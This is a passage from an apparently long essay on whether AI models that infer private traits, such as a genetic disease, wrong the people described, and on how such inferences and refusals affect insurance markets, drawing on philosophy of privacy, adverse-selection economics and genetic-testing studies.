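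Brian's case also combines inferring with telling. To separate them, Rumbold and Wilson imagine Annabel meeting Sherlock Holmes at a party, where he deduces her disorder from her stories. They accept that Holmes infringes her right by making any effort to work it out, even if he tells no one.

They limit this claim in several ways. People have no duty to avoid an inference they can't help making. A guest who tastes a friend's coq au vin may immediately realise that the friend did not spend the summer training as a chef. People also need to hold back only if they have reason to think a fact is private and the person would want it kept private, so Brian could publish the colour of Annabel's eyes. Finally, an infringement can be justified, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life.

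The second premise is the most doubtful. If giving consent is an act of communication, people can sometimes consent through behaviour that communicates something they didn't intend. They might also lose a right through carelessness without ever waiving it, a question Hanin (2022) raises in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture* about the actress who posts her DNA.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff focuses on the data that other people supply. If a minority of Facebook users state their sexual orientation, a company can train a model on them and estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who deliberately left that part of their profile blank. Their choice to say nothing doesn't protect them. Mühlhoff calls what they lose "predictive privacy".

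Mühlhoff has given different answers on whether a prediction alone violates predictive privacy. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff 2021) requires that predictions lead to decisions affecting someone's well-being or freedom, and expressly leaves open whether a prediction alone would count. In a 2023 paper with the same title, it is enough that the prediction could result in unequal treatment. A summary on the website of Mühlhoff's *Predictive Privacy Project* sets no such condition. The 2023 definition would cover a manager who has a list of probably pregnant employees but hasn't used it yet. However, its condition excludes very little in practice, because almost any sensitive estimate could lead to unequal treatment.

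### The argument that people may reason freely from what they know

The most direct reply comes from Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, which defends what it calls the Inference Principle. Anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The argument has three premises:

1. The person obtained each piece of evidence legitimately.
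2. Drawing a conclusion from such evidence is itself a legitimate step.
3. Whatever results from an unobjectionable starting point by unobjectionable steps is itself unobjectionable.

Mainz applies this to machine learning with an example. Jones often boasts about his pickup truck to his neighbour Tim, a data scientist. Tim trains a model on public data and finds that owners of this type of truck usually vote Republican. He then has the computer calculate how likely Jones is to do so. Jones doesn't want Tim to know his politics and is unaware that his truck could reveal them. Mainz thinks Tim has not violated Jones's privacy.

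Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view would be absurdly demanding. Suppose Tim knows that Jones wants to keep his politics private, knows what the truck would reveal, and knows he couldn't help drawing the conclusion. Tim would then have some duty to look away when Jones drives home, or to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about the truck. This is a strong objection to imposing such duties on neighbours, but a weaker one to imposing them on a company that builds a system to infer people's politics, since the company can easily avoid doing so.

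The Inference Principle also permits less than it seems to. Mainz concedes that companies obtain much of their data illegitimately, and that someone who tricks a person into revealing evidence can't rely on the principle. The third premise is questionable too. Noticing a neighbour leave her house is fine, but she would have good reason to object if someone wrote down the time she left every day for a year. Mainz could reply that keeping the record is itself an objectionable step, but a critic could then say the same of combining thousands of harmless purchases to estimate whether someone is ill.

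Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, deny that there is any moral right to privacy. They argue that rights restrict what people do, whereas acquiring information is something that happens to people, much as fear does. On their view, a person can wrong someone by how they get information, such as by breaking into a house, or by using it for blackmail, but not by coming to have it.

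They support this with a thought experiment about an all-knowing, morally perfect God. Few believers think such a God violates their privacy. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, replies that a God who can't help knowing everything does nothing wrong by knowing it. But a perfect God who could choose not to know would respect people's privacy unless something more important outweighed it. So the example shows at most that other considerations can override a right to privacy.

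### Inquiry as the wrong

The philosopher Lauritz Munch takes a position between these positions. In *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, he accepts that merely knowing something doesn't violate a right, but argues that inquiry is what violates the right to privacy. Inquiring means wanting the answer to a question and taking steps to find it.

Munch tests the idea on simple cases. A man hides a camera in someone's house but never watches the footage. A woman reads someone else's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs about its owner. Neither learns a private fact, but both have inquired, and both seem to violate the right to privacy. Someone who buys an X-ray device to spy on a neighbour but never switches it on hasn't started to inquire, so she hasn't violated the neighbour's right.

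This account explains the cases better than the others, but it leaves open which inquiries are wrong. Asking a colleague's friends whether she likes jazz is also an inquiry, and hardly anyone would object to it.

Another question is whether a statistical conclusion is good enough evidence to intrude on anyone. If most people with a certain habit have an illness, a man with that habit probably has it, but he may not. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, argues that there is no principled reason to treat such inferences differently from X-raying someone's safe. One purpose of privacy is to protect people from later abuse of information about them, and abusers don't need certainty, since a bigot may harass a man because he thinks the man is probably gay.

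### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Some philosophers locate the wrong in the belief rather than the search. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, distinguishes two ways morality might bear on belief. According to moral encroachment, moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified, so a belief that could hurt someone may need stronger evidence. According to doxastic wronging, a belief can itself wrong a person, because what we believe about one another is part of our relationships.

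Basu and Mark Schroeder illustrate the second idea with someone who has been sober for eight months after a drinking problem. A colleague spills wine on them at a reception, and their spouse smells it and concludes that they are drinking again. The spouse has some evidence and may never mention the belief, but seems to owe an apology for it.

Others reply that evidence alone should govern belief. The epistemologist Georgi Gardiner argues that when a belief seems to wrong someone, the believer has usually handled the evidence badly. In the wine example, the eight months of sobriety and the fact that people spill drinks at receptions are also evidence. If the spouse weighed all this and a relapse was still very likely, it would be odd to demand that they believe otherwise. Munch thinks people may sometimes have a duty to suspend judgement about others' private affairs, but acknowledges that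 this view requires a controversial assumption about how much control people have over their beliefs.

### From a person's belief to a model's estimate

Persson and Savulescu rely on the idea that people don't control what they come to believe. But when a model makes the estimate, the user chooses to ask for it and the developer chooses whether to train the model to refuse, so neither can say, as the dinner guest can, that they couldn't help it.

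Mainz's other main reason for allowing inferences is also much weaker when applied to AI models. Mainz doubts that merely having a thought can violate anyone's rights, and many people would resent a duty to control what they think. But a developer that trains its model not to estimate whether strangers are ill isn't restricting anyone's thoughts, because users can still draw their own conclusions from the same evidence.

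An unspoken inference is more like the dinner guest's realisation. A model that corrects the grammar in a woman's messages may form an internal estimate of her age or health. On Munch's account, this probably isn't inquiry into her health, because nobody is trying to answer a question about it.

The idea of doxastic wronging doesn't apply well to models. The spouse's suspicion hurts because of the marriage, but a model usually has no relationship with the people it describes. An estimate of a 60 per cent chance of illness also falls short of a belief that someone is ill. But the user may form that belief after reading the estimate. Someone who accepts a model's conclusion that their partner has been drinking could wrong their partner just as the spouse did.

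Moral encroachment is easier to apply because a developer can adopt it as a rule without deciding whether models have beliefs. Under this rule, a model would need stronger evidence to tell a user that a named person is an alcoholic than to tell them that the person is left-handed.

### Four versions of one inference

Suppose a woman called Ruth posts cooking videos online. One of her parents had Huntington disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, and she has decided not to take the genetic test. A model detects small involuntary movements in her videos that are typical of the disease's early stages.

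If the model is right but nobody learns of its estimate, whether it wronged Ruth depends largely on why the estimate was made. If the model was writing captions for her videos, she has little to complain about. If a researcher ran it on the videos to find out whether she was ill, then lost interest and never opened the results, the case resembles Munch's hidden camera. We can test our reaction by asking whether deleting the file would put things right. If it would, we were worried that someone might read it. If we think the researcher would still owe Ruth an apology, we believe the inquiry itself wronged her.

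If the model tells a stranger that Ruth is ill, most people would say she has a complaint, but under Mainz's principle that depends on what kind of thing the model is. If it is a tool like Tim's computer, the stranger has only drawn an inference from public videos. If it is more like a doctor who watches the videos at the stranger's request, it has disclosed Ruth's illness to someone who had no business knowing it. A chatbot that a company runs for millions of users seems closer to the doctor, because the company decides which questions it will answer. The Inference Principle covers only drawing inferences, so a developer could fully accept it and still train its model not to tell the stranger.

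If the estimate is false, Ruth has no illness for anyone to discover. On the common view, you lose privacy when someone learns a fact about you, so she has lost none. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone could violate their privacy. Munch disagrees because the inquiry took place anyway. Mühlhoff also disagrees, because people may treat Ruth differently whether or not the prediction is accurate.

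In the earlier example, a model flagged 519 people out of 10,000, and only 20 of those flagged had the genetic variant. If only true inferences can infringe privacy, the model infringed the privacy of those 20 and not of the other 499. Nobody could tell the two groups apart without testing them, and a model has to decide whether to answer before any test is done. On Munch's account, whoever ran the model inquired into all 10,000 people, including those it cleared. That seems right if the search itself is the wrong, but it also suggests that the wrong is usually small, since few people would feel badly treated if they learned that a model had found them healthy.

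### When the subject would rather not know

In the last version, Ruth uploads a video to ask about the lighting, and the model tells her that her movements suggest Huntington disease. Nobody else has learned anything about her, so the right to privacy, understood as a right not to have other people know things about you, doesn't explain what went wrong.

Genetic ethics has a separate idea for this, the right not to know. UNESCO's declaration on the human genome and the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, both from 1997, recognise it. The bioethicist Roberto Andorno defended it in 2004 as a matter of autonomy. He argued that people may find it unbearable to learn that they will develop an untreatable disease, so they should be free to decide whether to find out. He thinks a person generally has to make this choice explicitly, and that the need to prevent serious harm to someone else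 can override it.

Critics such as Rosamond Rhodes, John Harris and Kirsty Keywood reply that autonomy can't support a right to ignorance, because people need relevant information to run their own lives. Ruth might decide differently about having children or saving for her care if she knew. But Ruth already knows that her risk is 50 per cent and has chosen how to live with that uncertainty, and it isn't obvious that resolving it for her would respect her autonomy.

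The objection is stronger when the person doesn't know there is anything to find out. A doctor can't ask such a patient whether they want to hear about a particular disease without revealing that they may have it, and a model has the same problem. People can at least decline a genetic test, but Ruth avoided the test and still got an answer from a question about lighting. Before the model has seen anything, a developer could ask users whether they want it to mention possible signs of illness, and whether they want to hear only about conditions that doctors can treat.

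The right not to know gives a model a reason not to volunteer an estimate, but no reason to refuse if Ruth asks for one. That reason is weak when silence is dangerous. If her video showed a mole that looked cancerous, early treatment could save her life, and most people in her position would want the model to tell them.

### The complaint about being judged by statistics

Suppose Ruth's movements come from a harmless tremor. She might complain that the model treated her as one of a group of people who move similarly, rather than as an individual. The law seems to recognise this kind of complaint. If a bus damages a parked car and the only evidence is that one company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses, many people would not hold that company liable, even though it is probably responsible.

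*Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* explains courts' refusal to rely on statistics alone by pointing to the harm a trial can do. A defendant may be innocent despite the statistics, and a state that is ready to harm people on that basis leaves them insecure. This explanation is about what courts do to people, so it gives insurers a reason for caution but doesn't show that an estimate alone wrongs anyone.

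The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that using statistics is compatible with treating someone as an individual, provided one uses all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Even a blood test relies on what doctors have found in other people. But on this view, the remedy for a crude estimate of Ruth's health may be to collect more data about her, which would reduce her privacy. An estimate that depends less on Ruth in particular reveals less about her, but gives her more reason to complain that she was judged by other people.

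Benjamin Eidelson argues more narrowly that treating people as individuals means taking account of how they have shaped their lives through their choices. His account fits Herzog's example of the insurer who infers from card payments that a customer has chosen to eat badly, but not Huntington disease, since nobody chooses their genes. A model's estimate of Ruth's genetic risk may be mistaken or intrusive, but it is consistent with recognising that she runs her own life.

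### What this means for refusal

If inference alone wrongs nobody, a developer has no moral reason to stop a model from forming an estimate that is never disclosed and affects nothing. The case for refusing then depends on what happens when the model tells someone. That case is strong when a stranger asks about Ruth and weak when she asks about herself.

If inference alone can wrong people, a refusal would prevent some of these wrongs, because the model would not help a stranger make the inference. But it would come too late to prevent any estimate the model had already formed. To prevent that, a developer would have to train the model not to form such estimates, which would be hard because learning to predict text also teaches a model to pick up signs of who wrote it.

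Even then, the argument would not support basing refusals on the type of trait. Rumbold and Wilson accept that a good enough purpose can justify an infringement, which could cover a regulator who estimates borrowers' ethnicity to check a lender for bias. Their view also protects whatever a person has tried to keep private. Someone hiding a job loss from their family therefore has a complaint if a model works it out for the family, although few lists of sensitive traits would include unemployment. The same view gives no complaint to someone who writes openly about having diabetes if a model mentions it.

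## What happens to insurance when one side knows more

An inference about one person can change what other people pay for insurance, whether or not it wrongs the person it describes. Economists have spent more than fifty years studying insurance markets in which buyers and sellers have different information. Their theories apply to refusals because a developer that lets its model answer some people but not others is choosing who gets an estimate.

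In the population of 1,000, each of the 100 carriers has a 10 per cent chance of claiming 100,000, and each of the other 900 people has a 1 per cent chance. The effect on insurance depends on who knows which people are carriers.

| Who can identify the carriers | How a model could bring this about | What tends to happen if people can choose whether to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | It refuses everyone | Everyone pays the same price |
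| Only the applicants | It answers people about themselves but refuses insurers | Carriers buy more cover and other people buy less |
| Only the insurer | It answers insurers but refuses individuals | The insurer picks its customers and may overcharge them |
| Both | It answers everyone | Carriers pay ten times as much as non-carriers |

A developer has only partial control over which side knows more. Someone whose parent had Huntington disease already knows a lot about their own risk, and a large insurer can build its own model.

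### If nobody knows

If nobody can identify the carriers, the fair premium is 1,900 for everyone. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) shows that when customers are alike and dislike risk, competing insurers sell all of them full cover at the fair price. This policy protects people against the bad luck of being a carrier as well as of falling ill, but no carrier gets an early warning.

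### If only the applicant knows

Akerlof's classic paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what goes wrong when one side knows more, using the example of used cars. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both would gain from a sale. But only the owners know how good their cars are. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. A buyer values that car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody sells a car.

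Insurance can unravel like this in stages. Suppose five people expect claims of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. Each knows their own figure and will pay up to 10 per cent more than that for cover. An insurer that knows only the average will charge 3,000, so the two healthiest people leave. The average for the other three is 4,000, and when the price rises to match, the healthiest of them leaves too. The average is then 4,500, which is too much for the next person, and only the sickest still has insurance. All five would have bought it at a price that reflected their own risk. If they disliked risk more and would each pay up to 50 per cent extra, the process would stop sooner, with three of the five still covered at 4,000 each.

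Akerlof used this argument to explain why Americans over 65 found it hard to buy medical insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 per cent of those over 65 did. These figures fit his argument but don't prove it, because many Americans got their insurance through their jobs and may have lost it when they retired.

Rothschild and Stiglitz pointed out that insurers can do more than set a price. They can offer a menu of policies, each with a fixed premium and a fixed amount of cover, and design it so that customers reveal their risk by what they choose. To see how this works, suppose everyone in the population of 1,000 has savings of 200,000 and a logarithmic utility function, a standard way to represent dislike of risk. Insurers would then offer two policies:

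- Full cover of 100,000, for a premium of 10,000.
- Cover of about 21,000, for a premium of 210.

Carriers choose full cover because the small policy would leave them with a 10 per cent chance of losing 79,000, while non-carriers choose the small policy because full cover costs ten times their expected claims. With these choices, each policy breaks even.

The non-carriers lose out under this arrangement. They would pay 1,000 for full cover, but an insurer that can't recognise them can't offer it at that price, because carriers would buy it too. If the insurer made the small policy much more generous, carriers would switch to it. The carriers gain nothing from the arrangement, since they pay the same 10,000 they would if every insurer knew who they were.

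Rothschild and Stiglitz's theory complicates the case for having a model answer individuals but refuse insurers. In their theory, withholding a risk estimate from insurers doesn't get high-risk customers a cheaper policy, and it leaves low-risk customers with less cover. If high-risk customers disclosed their risk, low-risk customers would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

Insurers can't avoid the problem by selling everyone full cover at 1,900. A rival could attract the non-carriers, but not the carriers, by offering slightly less cover at a lower price. The first insurer would then have only the carriers, who cost it 10,000 each.

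The theory predicts no stable set of policies when high-risk people are rare, as they are for many genetic conditions. With only 10 carriers among the 1,000, full cover for everyone would cost 1,090 each, and non-carriers would prefer that to the small policy. A common policy would therefore displace the menu, but a rival would then lure the non-carriers away from it. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later revised the theory by letting insurers and customers choose what information to disclose. They found that a stable outcome always exists, in which everyone buys some cover at a common price and high-risk people add a second, undisclosed policy priced at their own risk. Carriers then do get a subsidy on part of their cover. This version may suit life insurance better, because a life policy normally pays a fixed sum whatever other policies the person holds.

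An estimate doesn't have to be very accurate to cause adverse selection. Rothschild and Stiglitz imagine drinkers who know that drinking raises people's risk of an accident, but not how much it raises their own. The theory still holds if people's estimates are right on average. The size of the effect depends on how much the estimates differ from person to person. In the earlier example, a model flagged 519 people in a population of 10,000 as possible carriers of a rare variant. If they learned about the flag, they could expect to gain 324 on average by buying cover at the common premium of 1,023. A carrier in the population of 1,000 has a much stronger reason to buy, because cover worth 10,000 costs 1,900.

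Evidence from real markets is less clear than the theory. *Econometrics of Insurance with Multidimensional Types* (2024) notes that the many studies testing for adverse selection have had mixed results. One reason is that people differ in how cautious they are. A cautious person may drive slowly, see the doctor often and buy plenty of insurance, so the people with the most cover can also have the lowest risk. Economists call this advantageous selection. Researchers therefore have to measure how people respond to learning their genetic risk.

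The law also affects whether the insurer learns what the applicant knows. Applicants traditionally have a duty of disclosure, so a woman who learns from a chatbot that she is probably a carrier may have to tell her insurer. A model's refusal to answer insurers therefore protects her only if the law lets her keep the estimate to herself.

### If only the insurer knows

Now suppose the only insurer has a model that identifies the carriers. Applicants know only that the average person has a 1.9 per cent chance of a claim, so each expects claims of 1,900 and will pay up to 25 per cent more than that, or 2,375. The insurer can turn away the carriers, who need insurance most, and charge the 900 non-carriers 2,375 each, which is more than twice what their cover costs.

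A shrewd applicant might notice that this insurer makes offers only to low-risk people. She would conclude that she is one of them and refuse to pay more than 1,250. If everyone reasoned like this, the insurer's profit would fall from 1,375 to 250 per customer.

*Inverse Selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a subtler version of this problem, in which the insurer knows statistics that its customers don't. Each customer knows how healthily they live, but not whether they have a hidden physical vulnerability. The insurer can't see either fact about an individual, but it has learned from its data how strongly the two are linked. It would like to use this knowledge to tailor its policies, but customers can then study the policies on offer and work out which habits the insurer considers risky.

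The insurer's best strategy depends on the link it has found. Over one range of possible links, it sells everyone the same full cover and reveals so little that customers can't tell whether their habits make them a better or worse risk than average. Customers then can't benefit from what they know about themselves, and the insurer can charge the most they are willing to pay. Outside that range, it reveals the link and offers a menu that sorts customers by risk, much as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's theory.

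Customers who don't reason this carefully can do much worse. If they believe whatever the insurer tells them about the link, the insurer can convince low-risk people that they are at high risk and sell them a lot of cover at a high price. It sells little cover to high-risk people, because it has convinced them that they are safe.

Brunnermeier and colleagues find that competition from ordinary insurers, which lack the data, reduces this advantage and makes customers better off. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistics also helps customers, but lowers the combined benefit to customers and insurer. The total probably falls because customers can then use what they know about themselves, so the insurer goes back to limiting some people's cover. Letting customers ask an AI model what the insurer's data show would have a similar effect to publishing the statistics. If the model answered insurers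 but refused individuals, customers would have neither the competition nor the statistics to protect them.

These results assume that the insurer commits in advance to what it will reveal. In work still under way, the same economists find that an insurer that can't commit gains much less, but only if its customers draw perfect inferences.

In most markets several insurers compete, and one of them may get a better model before the others. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of an insurer whose image model detects deteriorating roofs. The insurer can offer a lower premium to people with sound roofs, and if they switch, its rivals are left with the worse risks and may have to raise their prices. An insurer that could recognise non-carriers could do the same by charging them 1,800 while its rivals charged everyone 1,900. As other insurers caught up,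 competition would push the non-carriers' premium towards 1,000 and the carriers' towards 10,000. A carrier quoted 10,000 would have a good idea of what the insurer had inferred, so the insurer would no longer be the only one who knew.

### If both know

When both sides have the same information, neither can exploit the other's ignorance, but people lose a way to protect themselves. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes people who own claims to corn that pay out only under certain conditions, such as a particular kind of weather. They can protect themselves by trading these claims before they know the weather. If someone announces the weather before they trade, claims on the wrong weather become worthless and their owners can no longer protect themselves. Hirshleifer shows that people who dislike risk would pay to stop the announcement.

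The same happens in the population of 1,000 if everyone learns who the carriers are before buying insurance. Carriers can still insure against falling ill, but it is too late to insure against being carriers. Before finding out, each person faces a 10 per cent chance of paying 10,000 and a 90 per cent chance of paying 1,000, instead of a certain premium of 1,900. The average is still 1,900, but people who dislike risk would prefer the certain premium.

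How much this matters depends on whether carriers can still afford insurance. With the savings and dislike of risk assumed earlier, each person would pay only about 19 in advance to keep the carriers' identity secret if carriers would otherwise still buy full cover, but about 375 if they would otherwise have to go without.

Hirshleifer's argument has two limits. First, people who trade before the announcement don't face this loss. Similarly, someone who already has a long-term life policy at a fixed price can ask a model about their heart without affecting the policy. Second, people may be able to use the information to protect their health. Suppose carriers who know their risk get check-ups that halve it, from 10 to 5 per cent. That prevents five expected claims and saves 500 for each of the 1,000 people, before the cost of the check-ups. In this example, before anyone knows who the carriers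 are, everyone would be better off if both sides were going to find out, even if the carriers then went without cover. The argument for keeping people ignorant is therefore strongest for diseases that nobody can prevent or treat.

Hirshleifer also shows that information can be very profitable to the person who has it even if it doesn't benefit society. This gives insurers a reason to spend too much on prediction. The first insurer to identify the non-carriers wins good customers from its rivals, but sorting people by risk doesn't by itself prevent anyone from falling ill.

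### How much of the population's losses insurance covers

Economists usually treat adverse selection as a failure because it raises the price of insurance and reduces the number of people who have it. In *Loss Coverage as a Public Policy Objective for Risk Classification Schemes* (2008), the actuary Guy Thomas instead proposes judging an insurance market by its loss coverage, the share of the population's expected losses that is insured.

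Suppose applicants in the population of 1,000 know their own risk. If insurers must charge one price, 720 of the 900 non-carriers and all 100 carriers buy cover. If insurers price by risk, more non-carriers buy, but most carriers decide that their price of 10,000 is too high.

| | One price for everyone | Prices by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Non-carriers who buy | 720 | 810 |
| Carriers who buy | 100 | 40 |
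| Total buyers | 820 | 850 |
| Break-even premium | 2,098 | 1,000 for non-carriers, 10,000 for carriers |
| Expected claims covered, out of 19 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Loss coverage | 90.5% | 63.7% |

The single price shows the usual signs of adverse selection. The premium is above the population average of 1,900, and 30 fewer people have insurance. But insurance covers far more of the expected losses, because each carrier who buys it has the same expected losses as ten non-carriers.

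By this measure, a little adverse selection can be better than none. If nobody knew who the carriers were and 85 per cent of each group bought cover at 1,900, loss coverage would be 85 per cent. If applicants knew whether they were carriers but insurers did not, it would rise to 90.5 per cent in this example, because every carrier would buy cover.

All these figures depend on how many people we assume will buy at each price. With all 100 carriers buying at the single price, loss coverage is lower than under pricing by risk only if fewer than 210 non-carriers also buy. If every non-carrier left, the price would rise to 10,000, only 40 carriers would buy, and loss coverage would fall to 21 per cent.

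In *Insurance loss coverage and demand elasticities*, Hao, Macdonald and colleagues (2018) worked out when the result reverses. Elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If everyone has the same constant elasticity, a single price gives higher loss coverage when that elasticity is below 1 and lower when it is above 1. If elasticity differs between groups, a single price is sure to give at least as much loss coverage if the low-risk groups' elasticities are below 1 and the high-risk groups' elasticities are no lower than those of the low-risk groups.

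Suppose, as before, that 810 non-carriers and 40 carriers buy at risk-based prices, and that everyone has an elasticity of 0.66, an estimate that Hao and colleagues quote for American term life insurance. With a single price, the premium would be about 2,657, and about 425 non-carriers and 96 carriers would buy. Loss coverage would be 73 per cent, still better than the 63.7 per cent under risk-based prices. With an elasticity of 1.5, the single premium would be about 6,487, only about 49 non-carriers and 77 carriers would buy, and loss coverage would be 43 per cent.

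The estimates that Hao and colleagues collected are all below 1, ranging from 0 to 0.2 for American health insurance and from 0.71 to 0.92 for whole life insurance. This supports Thomas's argument, but Hao and colleagues know of no evidence on whether high-risk people respond more to price than low-risk people do. The estimates also come from markets in which most people had only a rough idea of their own risk. Someone who has learned from an AI model that they are unlikely to fall ill may be quicker to drop an expensive policy.

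It is also debatable whether loss coverage is the right goal. The University of Kent's *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* (2022) defends it as measurable, unlike the "utility" that economists usually try to maximise, and calls it "a matter of insurance arithmetic, not of ethics". But choosing it is an ethical decision. Loss coverage ignores the extra 1,098 that each of the 720 non-carriers pays under the single price, and it gives little weight to the 90 who drop their cover, because their expected claims are small.

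If loss coverage is the goal, better prediction by insurers can do harm by removing too much adverse selection. In *Loss Coverage*, Thomas gives this as a possible reason for new limits on insurers' use of data, although he thought big data was rather unlikely to improve prediction both greatly and rapidly. Some recent evidence supports his doubts. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* cites a comparison on French and Belgian motor insurance in which a general-purpose AI model for tables of data did not consistently predict claims better than standard methods. But that model used ordinary motor insurance records, and an insurer with access to someone's purchases or messages might learn much more.

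### When everyone has to buy

Compulsory insurance avoids most of these problems. If all 1,000 people must buy the same full cover at the same price, non-carriers can't leave and carriers can't buy extra. The premium stays at 1,900 no matter who knows what, and loss coverage is 100 per cent. Akerlof made a similar argument for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. He argued that even if everyone were willing to pay the expected cost of their own care, no private insurer could afford to sell them a policy, because at any price the policy would attract too many people in poor health.

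Under community rating, insurers charge everyone the same price. This solves only part of the problem if people can choose whether to join. Insurers can't use a model's estimates to charge higher-risk people more, but healthy people who learn they are at low risk can still leave, which raises the price for everyone else. Governments therefore often combine a single price with a requirement to buy insurance, subsidies or penalties for joining late.

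Insurers may also find other ways to select customers. They can advertise to people whom a model expects to stay healthy, or offer a cheap plan with limited cover that appeals mainly to them, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's menu. To prevent this, governments can standardise plans and transfer money from insurers with healthier customers to those with sicker ones.

Compulsory insurance also has drawbacks. It makes non-carriers subsidise carriers, which believers in actuarial fairness consider unjust. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the standard argument for making people buy insurance is weaker where advantageous selection is common, that is, where cautious, low-risk people already buy the most cover. A mandate may then simply transfer money from them to people who are overconfident or less worried about risk.

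The effect of a model's answer depends on what insurance the user has or will want. If a woman learns from a model that she is probably a carrier, this has almost no effect on the price of health insurance that everyone must buy on the same terms. But it could affect what she and others pay for life insurance, which is usually voluntary and priced by risk. The model cannot determine when she asks whether she will apply for a life policy next year.

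## What genetic testing has done to insurance markets

In theory, people who learn that they are at high risk will buy more insurance if its price ignores that risk. Researchers can check this by looking at what insurance people buy after getting a genetic test result. Some people buy more, especially insurance for long-term care. But few people know anything useful about their genes, and the cost to insurers seems to have been small so far. That could change if people could get good estimates of their future health without a test.

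### People who know they will need care

Huntington disease usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, and people die about 20 years after it starts. They typically need care for at least ten of those years, which long-term care insurance helps to pay for. *Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) used data on about 1,000 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with the disease, usually a parent, and had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. About 25 per cent of them had long-term care insurance, compared with 10 per cent of a general sample of Americans. Among those who later learned from the test that they carried the variant, close to 50 per cent had it.

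The insurance was a bargain for carriers of the Huntington mutation. The average American could expect a typical policy to pay out 82 cents for every dollar of premiums. Someone aged 40 with a 50 per cent risk of Huntington disease could expect $2.40, and a known carrier almost $4. Carriers could get this price without lying, because the application forms that Oster and colleagues reviewed asked whether the applicant had ever been diagnosed with Huntington disease, but not about genetic risk or relatives' illnesses.

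People at risk might also buy insurance because they have watched a parent need care. The best check is to compare carriers with non-carriers who also took the test, because children inherit the variant by chance. Carriers were about 30 percentage points more likely to have insurance. However, only 91 people took the test during the study. The researchers did not have their results and inferred 67 of them from symptoms or from what people said about their own risk. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

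Around half of the known carriers still had no long-term care insurance. Some may have expected Medicaid, the American public programme for people on low incomes, to pay for their care. Others may have assumed, probably wrongly, that an insurer would turn them down because of their genes.

### When a test only raises the odds

Most genetic tests reveal much less than the one for Huntington disease. The e4 variant of the APOE gene makes Alzheimer's disease two to three times as likely in people with one copy, but many of them never develop it. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick, Mathews and colleagues, 2005) followed 148 healthy people who each had a parent with Alzheimer's. A randomised trial had assigned some to learn their APOE result and the rest to get a risk estimate based only on their sex and family history.

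Within a year, almost 17 per cent of those who learned they had e4 (about eight people) had changed their long-term care insurance, compared with about 2 per cent of those who learned they didn't have it (about one person) and 4 per cent of those who got no result (about two people). The result did not hold up well in further statistical checks, and Zick and colleagues call it only suggestive. They found no significant differences in purchases of health, life or disability insurance.

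A second trial supports the finding. In *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance*, Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues (2010) report that 24 per cent of people with e4 had increased their long-term care cover or planned to, compared with 9 per cent of those with the most common combination of variants. These figures include plans, which are weaker evidence than purchases. Everyone in both trials also had a close relative with Alzheimer's, so they may have taken their test results more seriously than most people would.

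Taylor and colleagues also checked how well APOE predicts the need for care. Among about 2,000 older people in North Carolina, they estimated the chance of entering a nursing home over ten years at 12.7 per cent for people with e4 and 10.1 per cent for those with the most common combination of variants. Having e4 raised the risk by about a quarter, but in the trial, learning that they had it more than doubled the share of people who wanted more cover. People may react strongly to a prediction that would make only a modest difference to an insurer's costs.

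### Breast cancer genes and life insurance

Harmful variants of the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly increase a woman's risk of breast cancer, so a woman who learns she has one might want more life insurance. Zick (2000), in *Genetic testing, adverse selection, and the demand for life insurance*, reports that women with a BRCA1 variant did not buy more life insurance than women who had not taken the test. The women all came from one extended family in Utah, and the study measured how much cover they had, not whether they had changed it.

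A larger study, *Life Insurance and Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (Armstrong, Weber and colleagues, 2003), did find a difference. The researchers surveyed 636 women who had received genetic counselling or testing through the University of Pennsylvania. Only 27, or 4 per cent, had bought more life insurance since. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and existing cancer, the odds of buying more were about five times as high for carriers as for other women.

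That estimate rests on only eight or nine carriers who bought more, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 14. Divorce may also explain some of the purchases. Of the women who bought more cover, 36 per cent were divorced or separated, compared with about 6 per cent of those who made no change. A newly single mother has good reason to buy life insurance whatever her genes, and Armstrong and colleagues do not list marital status among the factors they adjusted for. The study is reasonable evidence that some carriers bought cover because of their results, but it doesn't show that this was costly for insurers.

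### Why the effects differ

Long-term care insurance covers the care that people with Huntington disease or Alzheimer's need. A test result can either raise or lower demand for life insurance. Someone who expects to die early gets better value from a policy, but Oster and colleagues point out that a carrier of Huntington disease also expects a shorter working life and expensive care, and so may have less money for premiums.

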